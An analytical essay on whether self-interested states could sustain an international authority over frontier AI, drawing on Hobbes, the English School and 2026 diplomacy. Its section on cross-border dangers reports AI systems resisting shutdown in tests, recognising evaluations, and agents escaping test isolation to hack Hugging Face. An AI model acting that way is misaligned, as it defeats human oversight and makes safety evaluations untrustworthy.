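# Can self-interested states sustain a shared international authority over frontier AI?

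## What would a shared authority over frontier AI be, and why might states want one?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. One such system can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft a contract, though newer models soon surpass it. Building these systems takes compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, which comes chiefly from specialised chips in data centres. Since 2023, scientists, heads of AI companies and a growing number of governments have proposed that states jointly oversee this work through an international body. Whether self-interested states could create, obey and sustain such a body is largely a political question, so a few political terms are useful here.

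A shared authority over frontier AI would be a body that states have empowered to set, check or enforce rules that bind them even when they disagree. States are sovereign, meaning that each has the final say over its own affairs and no legal superior. A state that signs a treaty remains sovereign, since it chose to sign and can usually leave. Because every state claims this final say, no government stands above them all, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Anarchy in this sense can be orderly. Letters cross borders and airliners land safely, though no police force or court can compel every state to answer to it.

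### From the proposals of 2023 to four kinds of body

In spring 2023 three founders of the AI company OpenAI called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to govern superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported them. The appeal of a central institution faded within a year, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper. Many observers had come to expect several overlapping bodies with different members and tasks.

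*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) groups the possible tasks into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would build scientific consensus among experts on opportunities and risks. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and spread access to it. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers, compute and models for work on safety.

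That scheme groups institutions by function, but a government deciding whether to join will also ask how far the body could go against its wishes. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) uses a scale from Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal that measures how precise the rules are, how strongly they oblige states, and whether states delegate the power to interpret and apply them to a third party. A state gives up almost no sovereignty under a vague, voluntary rule that it interprets for itself. It tends to give up the most when it delegates, because it cannot know in advance what the third party will decide. Bodies can then be sorted by strength into four kinds: convening, verifying, enforcing and operating.

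A convening body brings states together but has no power over them. One example is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. It draws on the work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of forty experts whose role is scientific rather than regulatory, according to UNRIC's *AI explained* (2026). A state that attends keeps its sovereignty and risks only unwelcome findings and some pressure from other governments. Ho and colleagues expected trouble even here, because governments care what the experts conclude and AI has no mature discipline comparable to climate science that could shield the experts from politics.

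A verifying body sets standards and inspects whether states meet them. How much a state gives up depends on how closely it is monitored. Under the Paris Agreement on climate, states report on themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization checks from outside whether governments adopt its aviation rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear sites. The nearest counterpart for AI would be detecting and inspecting large data centres. A member state still makes its own policy within the standard, but it gives up some secrecy and may fear that inspections will pass its secrets to a rival. Ho and colleagues warned that more intrusive monitoring makes agreement harder to reach.

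The UN Security Council is the closest thing to an enforcing body, one that decides and punishes. Its decisions bind every UN member, and it can impose sanctions or authorise force. Its fifteen members can thus commit well over a hundred states that have no vote in the matter, so those states give up a great deal of sovereignty. The five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) give up far less because each kept a veto. None of the four models of 2023 has comparable powers. Ho and colleagues left it to states to apply pressure, which they could do by refusing AI imports from countries that the organisation had not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. *International AI Institutions*, a later literature review of forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies, treats the enforcement of standards or restrictions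 as a separate model.

An operating body owns or runs the technology itself. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, runs accelerators that its member states jointly fund. Members of a similar AI laboratory that worked alongside national and private ones would contribute money and scarce researchers but give up little sovereignty. If only the shared body could build frontier systems, however, each member would lose the right to build them at home and would depend on joint decisions for a technology that its economy and armed forces might need. Shared access is also risky because a body that distributes powerful general-purpose AI may spread dangerous abilities with it, as Ho and colleagues pointed out.

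### Dangers that cross borders

A government might accept some of these costs if its own laws could not protect it. Four dangers give it grounds to think so.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot reliably stop them. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also describes a growing ability of leading systems to recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust. Behaviour in a laboratory is weak evidence about the scale of the danger outside one. When the United Nations (2026) released the report, the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, made the more limited claim that science cannot at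 present guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or in malicious hands. The panel sees a dilemma for governments, because if they wait for clear proof of a danger, they may lose the chance to prevent it.

In July 2026 some of this happened outside the laboratory. AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers around the world. About a week later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, during a test of their hacking ability that should have kept them isolated. The breach was not an international crisis, but an attack over the internet works in much the same way across a border. If the agents had attacked a foreign government, it would have had no authority over the company that ran the test, and it might have spent that week wondering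 whether a rival state was responsible.

The second danger is that a state or an organised group will deliberately use these abilities to attack another country's infrastructure. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023 of cyberweapons that search software for weaknesses and malware that keeps changing its form. A related danger is misuse by criminals and lone individuals. The United Nations panel fears that advanced systems will give novices abilities in fraud, hacking and biotechnology that once took years of training. In both cases, a country with strict rules remains exposed to one with lax rules, because people can use AI products from abroad and the harm can also cross borders.

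A government that expects military or economic advantage from AI will hesitate to slow its own developers while a rival's developers continue. Erdélyi and Goldsmith warned in 2020 that a contest for technological superiority would encourage developers and countries to cut corners on safety. Guterres said similarly in September 2026 that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety", as Asianet Newsable reported in *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). A shared authority appeals to states that would accept limits if their rivals did, because it might bind all of them at once.

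Many governments have another motive, which has little to do with catastrophe. A shared authority could give them a say over frontier AI, which they don't have now, and better access to it. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models and rely on systems they cannot build or inspect, according to the United Nations panel.

### Who builds frontier AI, and who follows

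The United States and China do almost all of the building. UN News (2026) reported in July that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. By the panel's figures, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, and 91 per cent of these models came from private firms. These counts are rough, because the supercomputer ranking can include only machines that outsiders know about, and a notable model need not be a frontier one. Control of the chips is even more concentrated, but it extends beyond the two leading countries. NVIDIA in the United States designs the chips, TSMC in East Asia makes them, and ASML in Europe supplies the most advanced lithography machines. Each has 80 per cent or more of its market.

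Analysts usually express China's distance from the frontier in months, by asking how long ago an American model reached the level of today's best Chinese model. The newest estimate, from late November 2026, is six to seven months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3, from the Beijing start-up Z.ai, that far behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed also suggests that the gap may grow to nine months, but this is speculation. The new estimate is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI found for 2023 to December 2025, when the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

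Government testers disagree about how far Chinese models are behind American ones. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US agency, judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported this but cautioned that the agency likely had a political agenda, and noted that an independent index showed the gap holding steady. In July Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the same model and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were only four to seven months behind, down from its estimate of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. The American agency tested mathematics, science and abstract reasoning as well as cybersecurity, while the British institute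 tested hacking and related skills, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*.

The gap between American and Chinese models looks much smaller on leaderboards. Stanford University's AI Index declared it "effectively closed" in April, Business Today (2026) reported, because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the lead at around 3 per cent. A lead of a few per cent is compatible with a lead of half a year, because the best models score close together and a small difference in points may represent months of work. Rankings also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap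 with US* (2026).

The most defensible estimate of the lead in late 2026 is about six months, give or take a few. That lead is real but short. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, so a follower six months behind is roughly one doubling behind. American security agencies said in September that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from US models by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. If the agencies are right, China's pace depends partly on American progress.

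The gap between closed and open models matters as much. A company runs a closed model on servers it controls and can cut off users. When it releases an open-weight model, it publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor its use or recall it. In figures from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. Ahmed gives a later estimate, from Mozilla, of three to six months. These figures overlap with the Chinese ones because many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and an average over many tests can hide a longer lag in a particular dangerous skill. They still imply that an authority that restrained only the leading closed laboratories would have only months before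 similar abilities were free to download.

What each state would give up depends on this distribution of power and on the kind of body created. A country without a frontier developer would lose little by letting inspectors into large data centres, because it has few of them, and it would gain some influence over systems built elsewhere. The United States, and China some way behind it, would open a strategic industry to their rivals' scrutiny, and an enforcing body might order them to stop work. Support for a shared authority has so far reflected this difference. In September 2026, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, but neither Washington nor Beijing signed, as Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Two days later, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Security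 Council for international controls on their own industry. According to Business Today's *Poorly managed AI poses existential risk*, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". China's representative, Fu Cong, called for wider cooperation but objected to cliques that protect the technological edge of certain powers. These two states have the most to give up, and a shared authority would need their consent more than anyone else's.

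## Does Hobbes's argument for a sovereign apply to states?

The best-known argument for submitting to a higher authority is about individuals. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that rational people would submit to a sovereign, a ruler with final authority over all of them, because life without one is worse. If his reasoning also holds for states, self-interest should eventually lead them to accept a common authority over AI and much else. If one of his premises is false of states today, frontier AI might still make it true, so each premise needs to be examined separately.

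### From equal danger to a common power

Hobbes imagined people with no common power over them, a condition scholars call the state of nature. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but Hobbes thought them equal in the way that matters most, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. If two people want the same farm, each can reasonably hope to get it, and whoever holds it cannot be sure of keeping it.

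People in this condition quarrel over gain, safety and reputation. Safety matters most to the argument because it draws even people who want nothing from their neighbours into conflict. A farmer who would be content with his own land cannot tell which of his neighbours want to take it, so his most reasonable protection may be to overpower them first, which Hobbes called anticipation. A few people who enjoy conquest are enough to start this, since those who only defend themselves will not last long. Hobbes thought that all people have a restless desire for more power, partly because they cannot be sure of keeping what they have without acquiring more.

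Hobbes called the result war even when nobody is fighting. War in his sense is a known readiness to fight that lasts as long as nobody has assurance of peace, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. People then have little reason to farm, build or trade, because others may take the proceeds, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Hobbes did not believe that the whole world had ever lived like this. As evidence that people distrust one another, he noted that his readers locked their doors and chests even in a country with laws and armed officers.

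Hobbes argued that the rational way out is for everyone to give up the right to do whatever they judge necessary for survival, as long as others give it up too. Anyone who gives it up alone exposes himself to attack. But people must usually promise now and act later, and Hobbes called such a promise a covenant. When neither side has acted yet and no power stands over them both, he held that any reasonable suspicion voids the covenant, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow.

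Hobbes held that suspicion releases a person from a promise only if it rests on something new, since a fear that did not stop him from promising cannot excuse him from performing. A promise made out of fear can also bind, so a weaker prince who accepts a bad peace from a stronger one must keep it until some new and just cause of fear arises. Hobbes allowed that people could make valid agreements without a ruler, but he thought such agreements too fragile to depend on. In his view, pride in keeping one's word is too rare to secure them, and fear of the other party is a poor substitute because people find out who is stronger only by fighting.

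People need a power that can make the punishment for breaking a covenant outweigh the gain. Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words." People create this power by each agreeing with every other to hand their strength and their right to govern themselves to one person or assembly, and to accept its acts as their own, on condition that the others do the same. The sovereign then commands the combined strength of all its subjects and can frighten any of them into keeping the peace. Hobbes thought bees and ants manage without a sovereign because their private good is the same as their common good.

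### The Foole

If people keep covenants out of self-interest, they seem to have no reason to keep one when breaking it would pay. Hobbes gave this objection to a character he called the Foole. The Foole accepts that covenants exist and that people call it unjust to break them. He asks whether breaking one might still be reasonable, especially when the gain would let someone ignore other people's blame and power. His example is seizing a kingdom.

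Hobbes's reply covers only cases in which the other side has already kept its part of the agreement or some power can enforce it. He argued that an act should be judged by what a person could expect beforehand, so a lucky outcome does not make a reckless breach wise. He also argued that nobody survives a state of war without allies. A man who shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join or stay with them only if they make a mistake, and he cannot count on that. Hobbes thought it unreasonable to try to seize a throne because the attempt would probably fail, and success would teach others to try the same.

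This argument works well against someone who will probably be found out and will still need allies afterwards. It is much weaker against a breach that can stay secret. If a breach would make allies unnecessary, only the first point still applies, and the argument depends on how likely the breach is to succeed.

### Why Hobbes stopped at the state

Kings have no common power over them either, and Hobbes compared them to gladiators, with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another. They keep forts and garrisons on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries, which he called a posture of war. Yet he never proposed a sovereign over kings. His reason was that this posture protects the industry of their subjects, so it does not lead to the misery that individuals suffer in the state of nature. A farmer behind a guarded frontier can plant a crop and expect to harvest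 it. The premise that life without a common ruler is unbearable is therefore false of states, or at least it was in 1651.

States are also harder to destroy than people. An enemy can stab a person in his sleep, but conquering a country takes an army and usually a long time. Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, found another difference by reading *Leviathan* alongside Hobbes's other works. States with similar numbers of obedient subjects have what Jaede calls an artificial equality of power. Equality tempts individuals to strike first, but it discourages states from attacking, because neither side can see an advantage large enough to decide a war. Hobbes also compared war for profit to gambling, in which few people succeed. If a state is defeated, its subjects may submit to the victor and keep their lives. In a late dialogue, however, Hobbes wrote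 that mutual fear may keep states quiet for a time, but that they will invade one another whenever they see an advantage.

Hobbes offered leagues between states in place of a world sovereign. In Chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, he is suspicious of leagues among the subjects of one state, because the sovereign already protects them. But states have no human power above them, so he considered leagues between them lawful and also "profitable for the time they last", which is until one member has just cause to distrust another. He thus expected states to gain from agreements that nobody could enforce, but he also expected those agreements to end.

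A person who submits to a government is still a person, but a state that submits to a government of states is no longer sovereign. In *On Silviya Lechner*, a reply to critics of her book *Hobbesian Internationalism*, Lechner calls this the sovereignty dilemma, a term she takes from Katrin Flikschuh. The reasoning that leads individuals out of the state of nature, which Immanuel Kant carried further than Hobbes, would lead states into a super-state that they cannot join without losing their sovereignty. Lechner concludes that a proper international authority would be a peaceful league of republics, whose duties to one another rest on covenant. The dilemma is less severe for a body that governs a single function, because its member states keep authority over everything else. But if economies and armies came to depend on frontier AI, that single function might be a large part of what a state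 needs its sovereignty for.

### Was Hobbes a realist?

Realists in international relations hold that states without a common ruler must rely on their own power, and that morality counts for little between them. Many of them claim Hobbes as a founder and cite his passage about gladiators. Monthathip, in *International anarchy?* (2025), argues that these realists read modern concerns into his work. Hobbes was responding to religious civil war, and he wrote about the relation between a sovereign and its subjects. Monthathip follows the historian David Armitage, who found that Hobbes has been regarded as a theorist of international relations only since the early twentieth century, when both supporters and opponents of the idea of international anarchy began to invoke him.

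Lechner objects to the realist reading because power in *Leviathan* is only a means to some future good, so we cannot predict what people will do from their desire for power alone. We also need to know what they want it for. On her reading, the state of nature is troubled because people pursue different ends and judge by different standards, with no common authority to settle their disagreements. A state of nature need not be violent, and she counts the internet as an example. Jaede is closer to the realists because he accepts that Hobbes's states are enemies by nature, but he finds in Hobbes many prudent reasons for them to leave one another alone.

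An argument may hold in a case its author never considered, so the history of Hobbes's reputation cannot settle whether his argument works for states. If, as in Lechner's reading, the main problem is the lack of a common standard, states may need someone to decide which AI systems count as dangerous more than they need someone to punish offenders. Even government testers in the United States and Britain, which are allies, disagreed about DeepSeek V4 Pro. But *Leviathan* also lists distrust as a cause of war, and two states can agree on a standard while each suspects the other of secretly ignoring it.

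### Nuclear weapons and the case for a world state

A more systematic test of the comparison between persons and states comes from the American philosopher Charles Beitz. Beitz, in *The Hobbesian situation*, and the chapter after it in his *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), asked what would have to be true for states to be in Hobbes's state of nature. He arrived at four conditions:

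- States are the only actors that matter.
- They are roughly equal in power, so that the weakest can defeat the strongest.
- Each can run its internal affairs independently of the others.
- No state can rely on others to follow common rules unless a superior power enforces them.

Beitz thought the world of the 1970s failed all four conditions. Alliances and companies acted across borders, a few states were far stronger than the rest, economies depended on one another, and states kept many agreements that nobody enforced. Parts of the test are stricter than Hobbes's own text, in which people without a ruler still live in families and form alliances. The condition about actors still matters for AI, because private companies build most of the leading models. A covenant between governments would have to restrain these companies, which are not parties to it. Hobbes would have seen little difficulty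 in that, since a sovereign can command its subjects.

Nuclear weapons cast doubt on Beitz's claim about equality. As Jaede notes, Howard Warrender (1957) and David Gauthier (1969) had already discussed whether the spread of these weapons might make states equally vulnerable. Gauthier thought the weapons were bringing states closer to the condition of Hobbes's individuals, and Gregory Kavka took up the comparison in the 1980s. Daniel Deudney developed it furthest in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argued that a state that cannot protect its territory from destruction fails at the task people need it for, so anarchy among nuclear powers is as dangerous as anarchy among persons. He opposed a world Leviathan, which might become a tyrant, and preferred arrangements by which states restrain one another.

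The comparison has two weaknesses. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the others are vulnerable to the great powers without being able to threaten them in return. More importantly, vulnerability alone does not lead to war in Hobbes's argument. His individuals strike first because a dead enemy cannot strike back. A nuclear power with missiles on submarines can strike back after losing its cities, so an attacker gains no safety by moving first. Equality between such powers has the effect Jaede describes, giving each a reason to leave the other alone. The United States and the Soviet Union lived this way for four decades, after failing in 1946 to agree on international control of atomic energy. They may have been lucky, and one failure of deterrence would have been catastrophic. But their example shows that states can be mortally vulnerable to each other for a long time without accepting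 a common ruler.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt went further in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). He argued that a world state, with a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, was bound to form, and guessed that it would take a century or two. In his account, two forces drive the process. Anarchy pushes states to develop ever more destructive weapons, which makes war between them ever less tolerable. Individuals and groups also struggle for recognition as equals, and any order that denies it to some of them remains unstable. He expected states to move through a series of stages, each solving a problem left by the last, until they reached collective security and finally a world state.

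Vaughn Shannon objected in 2005 that this leaves too little room for choice. Many leaders and peoples value their independence, and they can refuse to continue if they see where the process is heading. Another objection is that states that find war intolerable may rely on deterrence to avoid it and never feel a need for the next stage. Even if Wendt is right, his timetable is too long to be much help with a technology that changes within months.

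### What frontier AI changes

None of these writers was discussing frontier AI, so the steps from Hobbes's premises to AI in the following paragraphs are inferences. The facts about AI have their own sources.

AI makes strong states somewhat more vulnerable to weak ones. In *Leviathan*, the weakest man can kill the strongest by acting in secret or with allies, and AI can help with secrecy. The attack on Hugging Face showed how long the source of an attack can stay hidden. Open-weight models also give anyone abilities close to the frontier, so a small state or a criminal group might soon attack a great power with abilities that only the great power had a year earlier. But this falls well short of Hobbes's premise, because nobody has shown that a small state with AI could destroy a large one. A great power can also respond without submitting to anyone, for example by defending its networks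 or restricting what its companies publish.

Losing control of a frontier AI system would endanger every state, including the one whose laboratory built it. Each state would have to fear its neighbours' carelessness as well as their ambition, and neither an army nor the threat of retaliation would be much protection against carelessness. This may be the best Hobbesian reason for a common authority over AI, but it depends on governments believing in the danger. Hobbes thought that fear of death inclines people to peace, and his readers knew what civil war was like. No government has yet lived through an AI catastrophe, and one that doubts the danger has little reason to give up anything to avoid it.

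The opposite possibility, that AI will let one state dominate the rest, is a serious problem for the equality premise. If a lead in AI let one state disarm its rivals, that state would not need a covenant, and the others would have little to offer in exchange for one. The prospect of dominance could do harm long before any state achieved it. A government that believes the race will have a winner wants to be that winner, and one that expects to lose may consider sabotage or attack while it still can, which is what Hobbes calls anticipation. Striking first brings no safety against a secure nuclear arsenal, but it might against a rival on the way to dominance. The hope of dominance thus gives states more reason to fear one another while removing the equality that would make them willing to submit together.

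Hobbes argued that even if people are unequal, they should treat each other as equals, because those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. This advice suits the United States and China. The American lead in released models reveals little about secret systems or military uses, and China has few reasons to accept a treaty that treats it as the weaker party. If one state came to dominate, it might become the common power itself. As Jaede explains, Hobbes recognised sovereignty by conquest, in which the defeated submit in return for their lives. The dominant state would then hold authority over frontier AI without sharing it with other states.

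Promises between states about AI have much the same weakness. If the United States and China both promised to stop training more capable systems, but only the United States stopped, it would lose its lead in about half a year at China's present pace. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Yet Hobbes's account leaves room for a remedy short of a sovereign. He held that only new evidence of bad faith voids a covenant, so parties benefit from reliable knowledge of what the others are doing. He also held that nobody is a fit judge in his own cause, so he wanted disputes about facts to go to a third party with nothing to gain from either side's victory. Inspectors from a verification body could fill that role without an army.

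The Foole would be harder to answer. His strongest case was a breach that frees him from other people's power, and a secret training run that led to dominance would do that for a state. Part of Hobbes's reply still applies, because no government could reasonably count on success when the run might fail, be discovered, or produce a system its makers could not control. But governments would be judging these risks for themselves, often in secret and under pressure, and they would be tempted to try at lower odds if they thought they had more to gain.

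Hobbes's main reason for not proposing a world sovereign was that states protect their subjects' livelihoods and so spare them the misery of the state of nature. That is still true, and the AI race has so far brought most people new products rather than misery. This would change if AI attacks or an uncontrolled system left governments unable to protect anyone, because in Hobbes's theory people owe a state obedience only while it can protect them. States would then have the same motive to accept a sovereign that individuals had in the state of nature, but only after the disaster that a shared authority was meant to prevent.

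Even states that accepted all these premises would struggle to transfer the power a sovereign needs. A sovereign over persons is stronger than any one subject because it combines the strength of many, but two of the states that would be subject to an AI authority hold most of the known computing power for AI. The authority could not intimidate the United States without American resources, and it could hardly use those resources against the United States while they remained on American soil. States could instead transfer authority over AI alone, but Hobbes thought that two sovereigns over the same people could not live in peace. A body with the final say over AI and governments with the final say over everything else would soon disagree about what counts as AI. Hobbes's theory thus supports a league with trustworthy inspectors more readily than a body that enforces rules or operates AI itself.

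### Does law need a sovereign?

Such a league would have rules but, by Hobbes's standard, no law. Hobbes wrote that there is no law where there is no common power, and that a sovereign who makes the law cannot be subject to it. Daryl Levinson disputed this in *Law for Leviathan* (2024), arguing that constitutional and international law do bind states. He also saw two weaknesses in such law: no single authority settles what it requires, and nobody above the state has enough force to make it comply.

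In *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, a review of Levinson's book, Monica Hakimi welcomed the project but thought Levinson still judged law by how well it controls people. She separated authority, the accepted right to decide something, from coercion, the use or threat of force. She noted that Hobbes drew that distinction too, although he gave both to the same sovereign. In *Thinking Constructively About International Law*, Hakimi (2026) extended the criticism to her whole field, arguing that international law neither can nor should work like a sovereign's commands.

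Her article led to a debate on the legal website Verfassungsblog in the late summer of 2026. In *Good-bye, Hobbes?* (2026), Doruk Erhan agreed that law does more than command and also enables people to act together. But he pointed out that international judges worry about whether anyone will comply with their judgments, and sometimes avoid highly contentious cases for that reason. In his view, people turn to law partly because its words have consequences, which ultimately depend on force. He would keep the idea of a sovereign even if nobody ever holds that office above states. Veronika Bílková, also on Verfassungsblog, questioned whether moving beyond sovereignty was necessary or desirable.

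Hakimi answered in Verfassungsblog's *Thinking Constructively Together* (2026) that people use law to work out who may decide what, and that this kind of authority has to be shared. Using American policy in the Middle East under Donald Trump as an example, she argued that coercion without authority can destroy an old order but cannot create a new one.

Hakimi's account suits the early work of a convening or verifying body. Governments could come to accept inspectors' authority to decide whether a data centre meets a standard, as they accept many other decisions without being forced to. The United States and China would also be more likely to join a body that shared authority with them than one that claimed to command them. Erhan's worry becomes more pressing as the possible harm from a single breach grows. Trade law can survive many violations because the injured states can seek compensation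 and carry on trading, but a rule against building an AI system that nobody can control has to work the first time. Hakimi wants states to use coercion sparingly, but allows that it may sometimes be necessary against wayward actors. For the most dangerous AI systems, that exception could matter more than her general preference for restraint.

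## Can states keep common rules without a ruler above them?

Some agreements between states have lasted long after one member had just cause to distrust another, which is when Hobbes expected them to end. Governments have protected foreign ambassadors for centuries, even those of countries they were about to fight, and they mostly respect borders that no world police force guards. From the late 1950s, a committee of scholars and diplomats met in Britain to study how such an order works. Roy Jones named their approach the English School in 1981. In its best-known book, *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the Australian scholar Hedley Bull argued that states can form a society and generally keep its rules even though nobody governs them.

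### A society without a government

Bull had begun the argument in *Society and Anarchy in International Relations* (1966), which argues against the domestic analogy, the idea that states, like individuals, need a government to live in order. He repeated Hobbes's point that armed states still protect their subjects' livelihoods, and added one from the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza, that a state is less vulnerable than a person. He also doubted that fear of government fully explains order at home. People keep rules partly because they gain when others keep them, partly because they feel they belong to the same community, and often from habit. These motives can work between states too. Bull found John Locke's state of nature a closer comparison than Hobbes's. Locke's people share a law even though each of them has to judge and punish offences himself, which makes justice uneven and often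 biased.

In *Hobbes and the International Anarchy* (1981), Bull treated Hobbes as a philosopher of peace. In his laws of nature, Hobbes advised people to seek peace and to keep their agreements when they safely can, and sovereigns can follow the same advice.

Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* distinguishes a system of states from a society of states. States form a system once they have enough contact that each must take account of what the others do. Two empires that trade and fight can form a system without agreeing on anything. States form a society when they recognise some common interests and values, regard common rules as binding and take part in common institutions. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union prepared to destroy each other, yet they kept up diplomatic relations, recognised each other's sovereignty and argued in terms of international law. Bull took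 this as evidence that a thin society had survived. He also thought the struggle for power never goes away, so a society can exist and still be weak.

In Bull's account, this society serves a few elementary goals. States want to preserve the society of states against anyone who tries to rule all the rest, keep their own independence, and have peace. Like any society, they also need some limit on violence, confidence that others will keep their promises, and secure possession of what they have. These goals can conflict, and peace often comes second. European states fought Napoleon to prevent an empire, and in the eighteenth century Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up Poland partly to keep the balance among themselves. An agreement on frontier AI would help preserve the society of states if it stopped one state from using AI to dominate the others. But the inspections it needed would work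 against the goal of independence, at least for a government that guards its secrets closely.

### Five institutions

Bull used "institution" to mean a settled set of habits and practices that serve common goals. Organisations with a headquarters, such as the United Nations, fall outside this definition. Later members of the School call them secondary institutions because they depend on the older practices. Any rule needs someone to make, interpret, enforce and eventually change it. Without a government, states have to do this themselves, and Bull thought they did it through five institutions.

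The balance of power comes first because the others depend on it. It means that no state is strong enough to dictate to the rest. A state that strong would keep the rules only while they suited it, and nobody could retaliate when it stopped. This is a reason to worry about a decisive lead in AI even if the leading state has good intentions. But the balance of power can also damage the rules it protects, since states have broken the law and sacrificed weak countries to preserve it.

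International law defines who belongs to the society of states and what they owe one another. Bull thought that states obey it mainly from habit, because they want others to obey it too, or because a stronger state is pressing them, rather than out of respect for law. But he noticed that governments usually offer a legal excuse when they break a rule, which suggests that they want the rule to keep binding others. Governments can hardly offer such excuses over frontier AI yet, because they have agreed on almost no rules precise enough to break.

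Diplomacy helps states find out where their interests overlap, bargain, and keep accidents from turning into quarrels. If a company's AI agents attacked a foreign ministry, diplomats would have to persuade the victim that no government had ordered the attack, which would be easier if the two sides already talked regularly.

Bull included war in this list because states have used it to enforce rules and to stop would-be conquerors, and because international society restricts who may fight, for what reasons and by what means. War is also the greatest threat to that society, and nuclear weapons have made it a nearly useless way for great powers to enforce rules on each other. It could therefore do little to support an AI agreement between nuclear powers.

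The fifth institution is great power management, the School's term for the special role of the great powers. This institution matters most for AI because two states build almost all frontier systems.

### How much would states have to agree on?

Members of the School disagree about how much such a society can do. Bull set out the disagreement, which was first about enforcement, in *The Grotian Conception of International Society* (1966). Solidarists hold that states are united enough, or could become united enough, to enforce the law together against an offender. Pluralists hold that states can agree only on minimum purposes, which do not include enforcing the law. Bull leaned towards the pluralists in that essay because he feared that rules which assumed more unity than states had would weaken the modest rules that already worked.

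The debate later moved to human rights. *System, Society and the World* (Murray, 2015) describes pluralists as wanting minimal rules that protect sovereignty and order, and solidarists as paying more attention to individuals and their rights. Many solidarists would allow states to intervene in a country whose government abuses its people. Other states then have to guess at the intervener's motives. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia ended the atrocious Khmer Rouge regime, but it alarmed Vietnam's neighbours, and China attacked Vietnam in response. A state that attacked a foreign AI laboratory in the name of human safety would meet similar suspicion, and more if it had a frontier laboratory of its own.

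If the pluralists are right, states will easily accept a body that convenes them, but it is close to impossible to get them to accept one that enforces rules. A body that verifies compliance falls in between. States with opposed ideologies could accept inspectors if the rules were few, applied equally and covered dangers to every state, because survival is about the most basic purpose they share. They would not need a common position on free speech, privacy or the use of AI in policing, on which China and the United States are unlikely to agree.

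An enforcing body can work only if the solidarists are right about AI, because its members must agree on what counts as an offence and then join in punishing an offender who may be an ally or a major customer. An operating body needs still more agreement, because its members must also decide what the technology is for. States could conceivably reach this much solidarity on AI and on nothing else. Barry Buzan, who did much to revive the School, places pluralism and solidarism on a range that runs from states that barely coexist to states that share many norms and values. A common danger might move governments toward the solidarist end. As of late 2026 the pluralist view fits better, since the White House science adviser has dismissed a new global governance structure for AI.

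### When is the strong states' role legitimate?

According to Bull, a great power must be in the first rank militarily, and there must be other powers of comparable status. Its own leaders and other states must also accept that it has special rights and duties. Bull therefore did not count Napoleonic France or Nazi Germany as great powers, although both had strong enough armies.

Great powers can contribute to order in their dealings with one another by preserving the general balance of power, controlling crises and limiting wars. They can also contribute by using their strength over other states. One may keep order in its own region, two may respect each other's spheres of influence, or several may act together in what Bull called a concert or condominium.

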